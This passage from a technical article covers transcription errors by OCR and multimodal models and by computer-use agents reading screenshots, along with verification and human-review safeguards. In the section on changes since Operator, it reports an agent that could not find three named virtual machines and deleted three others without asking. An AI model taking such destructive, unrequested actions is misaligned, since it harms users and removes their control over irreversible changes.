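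With LLaVA-Phi3, a small older model, the method cut the share of extreme errors from 3.37% to 0.03% by withholding 10.5% of the words. An extreme error is one with a character error rate of at least 200%, such as a long invented sentence in place of a word. A filter based on token probability withheld about as many words but left the share at 1.96%. Only 76.7% of the words the method accepted were exactly right. It is good at catching long invented text but misses many single wrong letters, and it takes 4.5 times as much compute as one reading.

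Two different systems should catch more, as long as their errors are independent. Suppose each gets 2% of digits wrong and is equally likely to write any of the nine wrong digits. An error goes unnoticed only if both are wrong and choose the same digit:

$$0.02 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.000044,$$

or about one digit in 22,500. The systems would disagree on about 4% of digits, and a person would check those.

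Shared errors spoil this result. A smudged 3 that looks like an 8 to one system may well look like an 8 to the other. If both make the same mistake on a share $s$ of all digits, and their remaining errors are independent, the undetected rate is roughly

$$s + \frac{(0.02 - s)^2}{9}.$$

If a quarter of each system's errors are shared, $s$ is 0.5% and the undetected rate is about one digit in 200, more than 100 times as high. About 5% of ten-digit account numbers would contain an error on which both systems agree. A third system would not help if it made the same mistakes.

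Real systems tend to misread the same words. In the test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, all seven systems misread the same 946 of 32,892 Arabic words, when independent errors would have produced a few hundred such words at most. The systems may have misread some of these words in different ways, and a comparison would still flag those. In Greek, where the systems were more accurate, only 13 of 17,232 words were misread by all seven.

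The best system to check a transcription against is one that makes different errors, which for a multimodal model may be a conventional OCR engine. Gardella and colleagues saw hints in the Uruguayan archive that the two types of system fail in different places, but they say this needs more testing. Comparing two multimodal models' transcriptions can still expose invented text, since different models wrote different words for the same unreadable region.

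A weak second reader produces too many false alarms. DocTR got 30% of the identifiers in that archive wrong, so many disagreements with it would be DocTR's own errors. An organisation can choose between pairs of readers by running them on its test pages and counting the errors on which both readers agree and the correct values that a comparison would flag.

### Consensus Entropy

Comparing whole pages is harder than comparing fields, because two good transcripts can differ in spacing or layout. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score for how much several transcripts differ. The method calculates the similarity of each pair from the edit distance, converts the similarities into a probability distribution and takes its entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Low entropy is supposed to mean that the models agree. If the entropy is above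 a threshold, a stronger model reads the page again.

The worked example in the paper doesn't behave as described. It converts similarities of 1.0, 0.86 and 1.0 into shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which have an entropy of 1.09. Three identical transcripts would have equal shares and a higher entropy of 1.10, despite agreeing perfectly. An alternative is the average edit distance between the transcripts, which is zero when they are identical.

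Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had graded for quality. They compared it with asking a model to look at the page and grade the transcript. Both methods used the same second model, and the table gives their F1 scores out of 100.

| Second model | Overall: judge | Overall: Consensus Entropy | Best pages: judge | Best pages: Consensus Entropy |
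|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 | 72.3 | 66.1 |

Consensus Entropy was better overall, but with two of the three models it was worse at identifying the best transcripts. That matters because one wrong name or digit barely changes a page's similarity score or its CER. Page-level agreement is therefore useful for finding pages that need another reading, but critical fields need a separate, value-by-value comparison.

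### Review by a language model

A language model can also check a finished transcript for values that seem wrong. It may flag an invoice whose due date is before its issue date, or a patient whose age doesn't match the date of birth. But if it has only the text, it can't determine whether a letter came from Mr Martin or Mr Mortin.

Letting the model correct the text is risky for the same reason. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave transcripts to a language model without the page images. Its corrections improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but worsened six of seven in Arabic. It is safer to prompt the reviewing model to list doubtful values and explain each one, while leaving the transcript unchanged.

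*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, ACL 2026) provides the best estimate of how much such a review can achieve. Its benchmark uses 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images to test whether models report information that the damage removed or obscured. Every model did, more often for numbers than for text. Filtering the output with a language model reduced users' exposure to these hallucinations by 36% on average and by 88% in the best case.

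At the average rate, 64 of every 100 invented values would still get through. The reduction also doesn't show how many correct values a filter removes, so an organisation would have to measure that on its own documents. A language model is therefore a reasonable extra check before human review, but not a replacement for it.

### A queue for human reviewers

People should review every critical field that fails a check, that two readers disagree on, or that the transcription model marked as unreadable. They should also review some fields that meet none of these conditions, such as names on a list of detainees or the dose on a prescription, because an error would be serious and no easy check covers them. Whether they review the remaining fields depends on cost.

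Let $p$ be the probability that a value is wrong, $E$ the cost of an error, $r$ the share of wrong values that a reviewer catches, and $C$ the cost of checking one field. Review is worthwhile if the expected saving is greater than its cost:

$$p\,r\,E > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{rE}.$$

In the earlier example, a clerk's check cost €1, for two minutes of work at €30 an hour. Much of that time goes on opening the document and finding the field. If the software shows the value beside a crop of the image, the check might take 20 seconds and cost €0.17. With an error cost of €50 and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, the threshold for review falls from 2.2% to 0.37%. In the 1,000-field test example, the error rate was 0.33% on clean scans, just below the new threshold, and 9% on phone photographs, so only the fields from photographs would need review.

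The crop should come from the unrestored image and include the field's label. Many multimodal models are poor at giving coordinates, so the software can look for the value in the output of a conventional OCR engine, which records each word's position. Jin and colleagues located 85% to 98% of values this way. A value that the engine can't find should get priority, because it may not be on the page.

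A reviewer who sees the model's reading of "8" next to a smudged digit may accept it too easily. For fields where errors matter most, it is better for the reviewer to type the value from the crop before seeing the model's reading. Adding some values known to be wrong to the review queue shows how many errors reviewers catch, which gives an estimate of $r$.

To estimate $p$, an organisation can group the fields in its test set by page quality and by the checks they passed. If two readers disagreed on 500 fields and the model was wrong on 40 of them, $p$ is 8% for that group. When there isn't enough time to review everything above the threshold, reviewers should start with the highest values of $p \times E$. If an error could cost the full amount, a €20,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of being misread (an expected loss of €100) comes before a €40 receipt with a 20% chance (€8).

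Some organisations set a maximum error rate for values that nobody reviews. Jin and colleagues built their system to meet such a limit. For each value, it combines legibility, position compared with similar documents, validation rules and a second model's agreement into one probability. A statistical procedure then uses documents with known answers to choose a threshold that should keep the error rate within the limit. The table shows how many fields could skip review.

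| Documents | Stated confidence, at most 10% wrong | Full system, at most 10% wrong | Full system, at most 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1–1.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1–7.0% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| Advertising order forms | 0.1–2.9% | 70.8% | 41.3% |

The combined system is far better than stated confidence, but people would still have to check 72% of the fields on real invoices to keep the error rate within 5%, and even that rate is too high for payments. The models found the right value for only 52% to 64% of fields in these tests, so a more accurate extraction step would leave fewer fields to check.

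The threshold also works only while new documents resemble those used to set it. A new supplier, scanner or model version can raise the error rate without triggering any check. Reviewers should therefore regularly read a random sample of the fields that passed, which is also the only way to find a wrong name that both readers agreed on.

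## What a computer-use agent can read in a screenshot

The checks described so far need a finished transcript and time to examine it. A computer-use agent, a model that operates software by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes, often has neither. For example, it may read an invoice total in one window and type it into another within seconds. Screen text usually starts out perfectly sharp, which is an advantage over paper, but it loses quality between the display and the model.

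### From the display to the model

A program on the computer captures the screen, usually shrinks the image, saves it as a PNG or JPEG and sends it to the provider. The provider may shrink it again before the model reads it. Each step can remove text without an error message.

A capture contains only what the screen showed at that moment. Text below the edge of a window is missing, as is the end of a long name in a narrow column. Some drop-down menus belong to the operating system and don't appear in a capture of the browser page, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026). Agents typically receive one still image every three to five seconds, as *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) points out, so a brief error message can appear and disappear between captures.

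Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current guide for Claude agents, allows both PNG and JPEG screenshots and suggests compressing large ones to improve performance. Because JPEG can damage small text, the guide also recommends inspecting the images that the program actually sends.

Shrinking usually removes the most detail. The table shows how large an image each model accepts.

| Model and setting | Largest image | If the image is larger |
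|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 family | 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1.15 megapixels | The service shrinks it without warning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,576 pixels and 3.75 megapixels | The service shrinks it without warning |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, current toolset | 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches (3.75 megapixels) | The service rejects it |
| GPT-5.5, default | 6,000 pixels and 10,000 patches (10.2 megapixels) | The service shrinks it |
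| GPT-6 Astra, default | 30,000 patches (30.7 megapixels) | The service rejects it |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches (2.6 megapixels) | The service shrinks it |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 1,120 tokens | No published pixel limit |
| Gemini 3 and 4, "ultra_high" | 2,240 tokens | No published pixel limit |

The figures for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.7 date from May 2026, and the others were current in early December 2026. Google's *Media resolution* recommends "ultra_high" for computer use. OpenAI's equivalent is "original", the default for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4 defaults to "high", so switching models can change how much text remains legible even if the program stays the same.

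Rejecting an oversized image is safer than shrinking it silently, because the developer finds out that it is too large. But the developer's own program then has to shrink the image, and the letters end up just as small. Anthropic's sample code for this step still uses the older limits of 1,568 pixels and 1.15 megapixels. Anyone who copies it unchanged for Claude Opus 5.5 will send less than a third of the pixels the model accepts.

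### 13-point text on a laptop

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can operate a Mac. On a 16-inch MacBook Pro, it captures 3,456 by 2,234 pixels and shrinks the image to about 1,372 by 887. The smaller image fills 49 columns and 32 rows of patches, or exactly the 1,568 patches that Claude's standard tier allows. No setting changes this size, and the documentation mentions no larger one for high-resolution models.

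At its standard setting, this display uses two pixels per point in each direction. With capitals again at about 70% of the type size, one in 13-point text is

$$0.7 \times 13 \times 2 \approx 18 \text{ pixels}$$

tall on the screen and $18.2 \times 1{,}372 / 3{,}456 \approx 7$ pixels tall in the image that the model receives. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| What the model receives | Capital | Lower-case *x* |
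|---|---|---|
| Full capture (GPT-6 Astra, default) | 18 | 12 |
| Claude Code, 13-point text | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Code, 20-point text | 11 | 8 |
| Zoomed crop of 1,372 × 887 screen pixels | 18 | 12 |
| Claude's high-resolution limit (2,383 × 1,540) | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" (about 1,980 × 1,280) | 10 | 7 |
| Capture resized to 1,280 × 720 | 6 | 4 |

A 7-pixel capital is a little above the height at which most models in Vohra and Xu's test began to fail on random codes. At that size, an agent can read a menu item but may misread an account number. Increasing the application's font size from 13 to 20 points makes capitals 11 pixels high, though fewer rows then fit on the screen. The zoomed crop restores the full 18 pixels but covers only about a sixth of the screen.

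Anthropic recommends 1,280 by 720 pixels as a starting size for the 4.6 models. The advice is about click accuracy, and on this laptop it would leave 13-point capitals only 6 pixels tall. It works better for an agent with its own virtual display. If that display runs at 1,280 by 720, screenshots don't need shrinking, and 13-pixel text has capitals about 9 pixels tall. But zooming in on a screenshot can't add detail, because the display was drawn at that resolution.

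### Zoom

In Anthropic's current toolset, the model can zoom in on a region of the screen by specifying its corners, and the program captures that region again at full resolution. Zoom is on by default, but was off by default in the previous version. As with scans, the crop has to come from the full-size image, not the shrunken one.

Claude uses zoom when someone asks about text that is too small to read in the screenshot. If it doesn't zoom, Anthropic suggests asking about a specific region or element. But Claude can misread a digit without detecting the error, so for critical fields it is safer to instruct the agent to zoom in every time before it uses the value.

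Writing the value out first also helps the agent. Shi found that with characters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 10.7 points lower when it answered directly from the image than when it worked from its own transcript, even where it could transcribe the relevant text. The gap disappeared only at 24 pixels, and larger models in the same family had it too. A written value also remains available if the program deletes old screenshots to save tokens.

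Tests of zoom mostly measure click accuracy. In *GUI-Lens* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose successively smaller crops and clicked the right element 96.8% of the time on ScreenSpot-V2, a benchmark of phone, desktop and web screenshots. The best earlier result was 1.5 points lower. But Anthropic found that cutting screenshots into fixed tiles didn't improve click accuracy. Neither result shows how much zoom reduces misread values.

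### Finding a button and reading a value

ScreenSpot-V2 measures grounding, the ability to find the screen element that an instruction describes. If the instruction is to click "Submit", the model already knows the word and only has to pick the best match from perhaps 40 labels, with the button's colour and position to help. To read an invoice total, the model must get every digit right without a list of candidates. Blur that leaves "Submit" easy to tell from "Cancel" can still make the model read €1,380 as €1,330.

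Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested grounding on degraded screenshots. Random noise, blur, and changes in colour and contrast did little harm. The largest drop was 5.27%, for the model OS-Atlas on blurred images. Low resolution, with each image limited to 200,704 pixels in total (equivalent to a 448 by 448 square), did much more harm.

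| Targets | OS-Atlas, high resolution | OS-Atlas, low | UGround, high resolution | UGround, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.3% | 44.9% | 86.8% | 70.2% |
| Text on phones | 94.1% | 72.4% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| Text on desktops | 92.8% | 48.5% | 94.9% | 85.1% |
| Text on web pages | 89.3% | 43.2% | 91.9% | 65.8% |

At this limit, a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot shrinks to about 597 by 336 pixels, and the capitals in 13-pixel text are less than 3 pixels tall. Most models can't read random codes at that height, yet UGround found 85% of the text targets on desktops. Screenshots and fonts in the benchmark vary in size, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a good grounding score doesn't prove that a model can read the screen.

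Both models are now old. The 27-billion-parameter model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) scored 97.5% on the same benchmark. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has high-resolution screenshots of professional software, it scored 76.6% without zoom.

*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could point at much smaller pieces of text in screenshots of 1,024 by 768 pixels. Claude Fable 5 found the right word 90.2% of the time but the right single character 70.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.8% on words and 48.1% on characters. These figures aren't reading error rates either, because the instruction specifies the target and a single letter is a very small area to hit.

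Some of the errors have nothing to do with vision. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 3.1% across the whole benchmark because it mostly gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels. When Sacco and colleagues converted the coordinates to pixels, its score rose to 78.1%.

### RealGUINoise

Benchmarks of complete tasks are closer to real use. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared seven agents on clean and disturbed versions of 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The 42 types of disturbance included pop-ups, delays, misleading labels and changes in appearance.

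Visual noise reduced task success by 6.6% for Claude's agent, 41.4% for the web agent Browser-Use and 62.5% for the phone agent AppAgent, relative to their results on clean screens. The average drop across agents was 16.0%, the smallest among the four categories of disturbance. Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, reduced success by 35.3%.

These figures are a weak basis for choosing an agent. Claude's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other two on GPT-5.5, so the model may explain part of the difference. AppAgent completed only 40% of the 35 phone tasks on clean screens, so its percentage depends on a small number of tasks.

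Wu and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about how well agents read degraded text. They created the noise by editing the code of web pages and apps, for example to add an overlay, enlarge the font or rotate the screen, and didn't compress the screenshots. Two of the changes that most resemble a poor image, a blurred greyscale page and washed-out colours, had almost no effect on task success, but an agent can complete many web tasks without reading any critical value.

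### Misreadings that repeat

In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) directly measured how much misreading lowers an agent's success rate. Their agent learned to use simulated Chinese phone apps from an exact text list of everything on the screen. It completed 87.5% of new tasks when given such a list, but only 43.0% when Qwen3-VL-4B produced the list from half-size screenshots.

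Further tests on an earlier version of the agent separated two causes of failure. Misreadings, mostly elements that the model left out, lowered success by 47.0 points, and correct elements in the wrong order lowered it by 21.8 points. Xu and Wang chose a cheap model to leave a gap to study, so a stronger model would probably lose less.

When the model misread an element in one run, it misread it again in another run 73.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% if the errors had been independent. When it got the same text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter model given full-size screenshots repeated its errors just as often. The simulated apps draw a repeated screen identically each time, which makes repeated errors more likely than on a real computer. Still, a second screenshot of an unchanged screen is a poor check on the first reading, while zooming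 in or changing the font size at least gives the model different pixels.

Repeated errors are also easier to correct. Xu and Wang trained the small model on 2,004 screenshots paired with their exact text, and the agent's success rose to 80.9%. Training the agent itself on about as many screenshots gave only 55.6%. In apps not included in the training, the model made fewer reading errors, but task success did not measurably improve. This approach therefore suits an organisation whose agent uses the same few programs every day.

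### Compressed screenshots and remote desktops

No published test appears to measure how accurately agents read values from JPEG screenshots at ordinary quality settings or from remote-desktop video. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) examines how compression affects text drawn as 1,280 by 720 images, but it tests models on answering questions rather than operating a computer.

The closest result comes from *Sema* (2026), a system that reduces each 1,024-pixel square of the screen to a few hundred bytes of learned codes before sending it to an agent. Accuracy on text-heavy tasks was 94.0% with the original images and 75.5% with the compressed images alone. Adding the screen's text as a separate stream raised accuracy to 93.3%. Sema compresses images much more heavily than a normal JPEG does, so these results can't predict accuracy at JPEG quality 60.

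Developers do use such settings. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is using more tokens than I expected*, a developer describes sending JPEG screenshots at quality 60. The developer reports wrong clicks only after switching to the low resolution setting, but the model could start misreading small digits before that without anyone noticing.

Remote-desktop connections usually compress the picture before it reaches the local screen, so even a PNG capture contains damage that the agent's own settings can't prevent. Many remote-desktop programs send a rough image first and sharpen it once the screen stops changing, so a capture taken right after a click is the least reliable. A screen recording is worse still with Gemini's default settings, because each video frame gets 70 tokens, compared with 1,120 for a still image. The setting for text-heavy video allows 280 tokens per frame.

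An organisation can fill this gap for its own setup in about an hour. It can display a hundred random eight-digit numbers in the remote window, in the font the real program uses, and capture them immediately and again after two seconds. Comparing the agent's transcript with the known numbers gives an error rate for each case.

### Exact text from page code and accessibility data

Software often stores the text in a screenshot as characters too, which don't have to be recognized from an image. A web page's code contains its text, and many programs expose accessibility data, the labels that screen readers speak aloud to blind users. In both, an O and a 0 are different characters, however small they look on screen.

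*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) compared screenshots with accessibility data on 358 desktop tasks, using Qwen3-VL-32B. The model completed 7.0% of the tasks from screenshots, 15.6% from accessibility data and 20.7% from a shortened, reorganised version of that data. The improvement could come from better reading, but also from the position of each element, which accessibility data includes. In one example, the screenshot agent recognised a dialog box but kept clicking in the wrong place.

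Accessibility data also has faults. It can include hidden elements, list the same element several times, or fail to show that a dialog box is covering the page. In one example, an agent that relied on the raw data tried to click on things behind the dialog box. In Wu and colleagues' test, agents with access to such structured data were not consistently more robust than those without it.

According to *Sema*, the data can be missing altogether in games, remote desktops and web pages that draw their contents as a picture. The system then falls back on ordinary OCR, and the usual reading errors return.

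Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer tools that read web pages directly. Claude Code operates the screen only if it can't use a direct connection to the service, a command or a browser extension. Screenshots and page text also work well together. In a sample program from OpenAI, the model opens a parcel notice and reports the pickup code from a screenshot, and the program prints the text from the page's code next to the model's answer.

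For critical fields, the agent should take the value from the page code, the accessibility data or an exported file, and use the screenshot to confirm that the value is visible and belongs to the right label. This doesn't work for a scanned invoice open in a browser, because the page code contains only a link to the image. The agent should instead download the original file and read it at full resolution, since a screenshot would shrink the image again.

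## Preventing wrong actions on misread text

When a computer-use agent acts on a misread amount, it puts the error into a payment, a message or a record. The wrong amount then appears in the bank's form or the company's database as clear text, with no sign that it came from a smudged scan, and later steps treat it as fact. If an agent enters an invoice for €1,380 as €1,880, the payment, the month's accounts and the supplier's balance will agree with one another even though all three are wrong.

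### Operator and the 60 letters

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) documents an early example of the problem. In one test, Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, had to find the genome of an Ebola virus strain in a public archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten trials but never reported the sequence correctly, because it misread or miscounted the letters.

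Operator could have produced that result even if it read most of the page correctly. If it read each letter correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 60 right with probability $0.97^{60} \approx 0.16$, and would fail ten times in a row about 17% of the time.

Operator had similar trouble with Bitcoin wallet addresses and API keys, which programs use like passwords to identify themselves to a service. The language prior doesn't help with such random strings. Operator could have copied and pasted them, but it almost always read them off the screen and typed them. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of trials, while GPT-4o, the model behind it, had succeeded in 86%, presumably by using text commands instead of screenshots. Operator also made mistakes when editing code on screen, and these sometimes compounded until it ran out of time trying to fix them.

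OpenAI also ran the agent without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order

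OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these errors to misreading, so 13% is not a misreading rate. Still, misreadings pose the same problem as the wrong date in the reminder. The date takes seconds to correct, but someone has to notice the error before the patient misses a dose.

*Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (Lee, 2025) describes a clear case of a misread quantity. Lee gave Operator, by then running on the newer o3 model, an image of a shopping list and asked which items had ticks. The agent read the "(5)" after bananas as 15, perhaps because the opening bracket looked like a 1. It also included five items without ticks and left out Cheerios.

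Lee had the agent correct the list before it opened the grocery shop's website. Asking for the list first exposed the error, but Lee recognised it only because he knew what he wanted to buy. A rule that rejects impossible quantities would have missed the error, because fifteen bananas is a plausible order.

### What has changed since Operator

Agents now complete far more of their tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, Operator's model scored 38.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 75%, above human performance, according to AI Productivity. On OSWorld 2.0, a different test, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

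They also take fewer actions that nobody asked for. In OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to the developer site Tenten. Neither kind of score measures how often an agent copies a value wrongly, which can lead it to pay the wrong amount even when it follows its instructions.

When a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), the model couldn't find machines with those names and deleted three others without asking, according to Enterprise DNA. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had warned in the system card that the model might look for alternatives and take destructive action instead of consulting the user. Nobody has suggested that the model misread the names, but a misread name can create the same situation, because the agent then searches for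 something that doesn't exist. The agent should stop when it finds no exact match, rather than choose the closest one.

Consumer agents have gained more ways to act. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced Dots in September 2026, always-on agents that can send email and make purchases. According to Voorhees in *OpenAI’s Dots*, they use plugins that the user has connected to ChatGPT and their own virtual computer. A plugin can supply a date or an amount as characters, so the agent doesn't have to read it from a screenshot. The agent still has to read scans, photographs and websites without a plugin visually.

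Getting agents to check their finished work is still a research problem. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), about a partnership with a contract software company, describes efforts to train agents to verify that their work meets the original requirements. Until agents can do this reliably, the program around them has to do much of the checking.

### Safeguards between reading and acting

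The agent should first look for the exact text in the page's code, accessibility data or an exported file, or use a copy button to get it. Operator's behavior suggests that the agent needs an explicit instruction never to type a long identifier from a screenshot.

Text pasted from the clipboard can also be wrong. MetaMask's *Clipboard hacking*, a help page from the maker of a cryptocurrency wallet, describes malware that watches for copied wallet addresses and replaces them with a thief's. MetaMask still offers copy buttons because the addresses are too long to type comfortably. Software should therefore compare the full pasted string with the one on the source page. This also catches a selection that missed the last few characters.

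If the value exists only in an image, the agent should zoom in on the original and read the field again. The second reading should come from a separate request that includes the crop but not the first answer, because seeing the first answer could influence the second.

After the agent types the value, software should read the form field back through the page's code. This catches missed keystrokes and changes the form makes itself. For example, a form that expects a decimal point might turn the German-style amount "1.380,00" into 1.38. The comparison has to use the source rather than the agent's own note of what it read, because a misread digit in the note would match the field.

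The next step is to validate the values the agent has read. Check digits can catch an error in an account number, and a purchase order can confirm an amount. A supplier's saved bank details are better evidence than either the agent's reading or a valid check digit, because a valid number can belong to someone else. If a value fails validation, the program should block the action rather than let the agent adjust it.

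Human confirmation should come last because earlier steps can remove many errors without using anyone's time. Those steps also give the reviewer better evidence, such as a crop of the source and a note of any disagreement between readings.

### When the confirmation shows the misread value

OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to limit the harm from Operator's mistakes. The agent was supposed to ask the user before it did anything with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI says this cut the risk by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, the agent asked in 92% of the cases that needed a confirmation.

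In May, when Operator moved to o3, OpenAI (2025) reported an improvement to 94%, with confirmations for all financial transactions in the test set. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave 91.0% for Operator's successor and new measurements of 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of limitations in the test, so differences of one or two points between these agents mean little.

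Asking is only half of the safeguard. Let $c$ be the share of risky actions for which the agent asks, and $v$ the share of errors that the user notices when asked. If the user stops every error they notice, then

$$\text{reduction in errors} = c \times v.$$

With $c = 0.92$, a 90% reduction requires $v \approx 0.98$. This calculation is rough because OpenAI's two figures measure different things and may come from different tests, but it suggests that the 90% reduction depends on users noticing almost every mistake.

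That is believable for the five serious errors in the everyday tasks. People know whom they meant to email and what they wanted to eat, but someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice may never have read it. If the agent asks, "Pay €1,880 to this supplier?", that person can't tell from the question that the invoice lists €1,380.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments have a misread amount, and the agent asks the user to confirm every payment. If users notice 98% of the errors, 0.2 wrong payments get through on average. If they notice only the 5% where they happen to remember the price, 9.5 get through. The agent already asks every time, so more confirmations won't help, but showing users a crop of the invoice can. If that lets them catch 90% of the errors, one wrong payment gets through on average.

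ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that Dots use, has the same weak point. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This protects well against purchases the user never wanted, but with Lee's shopping list, the screen would show 15 bananas and the correct price for 15. Only someone who remembered the list would object, and the system's record would show that the user had approved the order.

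Tenten advises that approvals show the target, scope and expected change, but these details wouldn't expose a misread account number, because it would appear as the target. Automatic review has the same limit if it is given only the proposed action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) mentions a separate check before Dots act. To catch a misreading, such a check would need the source image or another record of the correct value.

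Users may also stop reading approval screens closely, because screens that are nearly always right give them little reason to. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt in which people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. That percentage may not apply to agents, since people may take more care with a payment than with a browser warning.

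AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) recommends saving live human approval for actions that are both irreversible and high-stakes. For reversible actions, it suggests letting the agent proceed and offering an undo button or a summary to read later. This saves users' attention, but an undo button doesn't help with an unnoticed misreading unless the summary shows where the value came from. For instance, a wrong appointment date looks normal in both a summary and a calendar.

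Users may not always approve every purchase themselves. Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A spending limit catches only misread amounts that are above the limit. A €2,000 limit would stop a payment of €18,800 but not one of €1,880.

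### A bank transfer from reading to approval

Suppose a company's agent has to pay a deposit to a new supplier, Lindner Papier. The request is a one-page scan with no line items or tax. The amount is €1,380.00, but the 3 is smudged. The account number is AT61 1904 3002 3457 3201. The company has no purchase order or saved bank details to check these against.

The company would probably need its own agent for this, because ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, in OpenAI's 2025 tests.

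The agent first opens the scan in a browser, where it gets one digit of the account number wrong and misreads the amount as €1,880.00. The table shows what happens to both values at each safeguard.

| Step | Account number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First reading from the screenshot | One digit wrong | €1,880.00 |
| Search for exact text | None, because the page is a scan | None |
| Second reading from the full-size crop | Correct | Still €1,880.00 |
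| Comparison of the bank form with the second reading | Matches | Matches |
| Validation | Check digits are valid | Valid format, but nothing to compare it with |
| Confirmation | Clerk checks it with the supplier | Depends on what the clerk sees |

Zooming in corrected the account number because its digits were small but undamaged. It didn't help with the amount, because more pixels can't show whether a smudge that looks like an 8 is one. The comparison with the bank form showed only that the agent had typed what it read. Valid check digits don't prove that the account belongs to Lindner, so the clerk calls the supplier on a phone number that didn't come from the request.

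The amount now depends on the approval screen. A basic version asks:

> Pay €1,880.00 to Lindner Papier, AT61 1904 3002 3457 3201?

The name and account are right and the amount is reasonable, so the clerk approves it. Lindner receives €500 too much.

A better screen shows a crop of the original scan, including the words "Deposit due", and hides the agent's reading. The clerk types the amount from the crop. If the clerk types 1,380, the program blocks the transfer because the amount differs from the agent's reading. If the clerk can't tell whether the digit is a 3 or an 8, pressing an "unreadable" button should also block the transfer. In either case, the clerk can ask about the amount during the call to Lindner.

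At the earlier rates, each check costs €0.17 and catches 90% of errors. With a typical error costing €500, this step pays for itself when more than about one amount in 2,700 is wrong. The company could skip it for a €5 purchase but should keep it for deposits like this one.

Once Lindner confirms €1,380.00, the agent corrects the form, and the program compares the form with the confirmed amount before sending the payment. The program should also save the crop with the amount and a note that the supplier confirmed it. An agent that later reconciles the accounts can then tell this amount from one that a model read off a screen and nobody checked.
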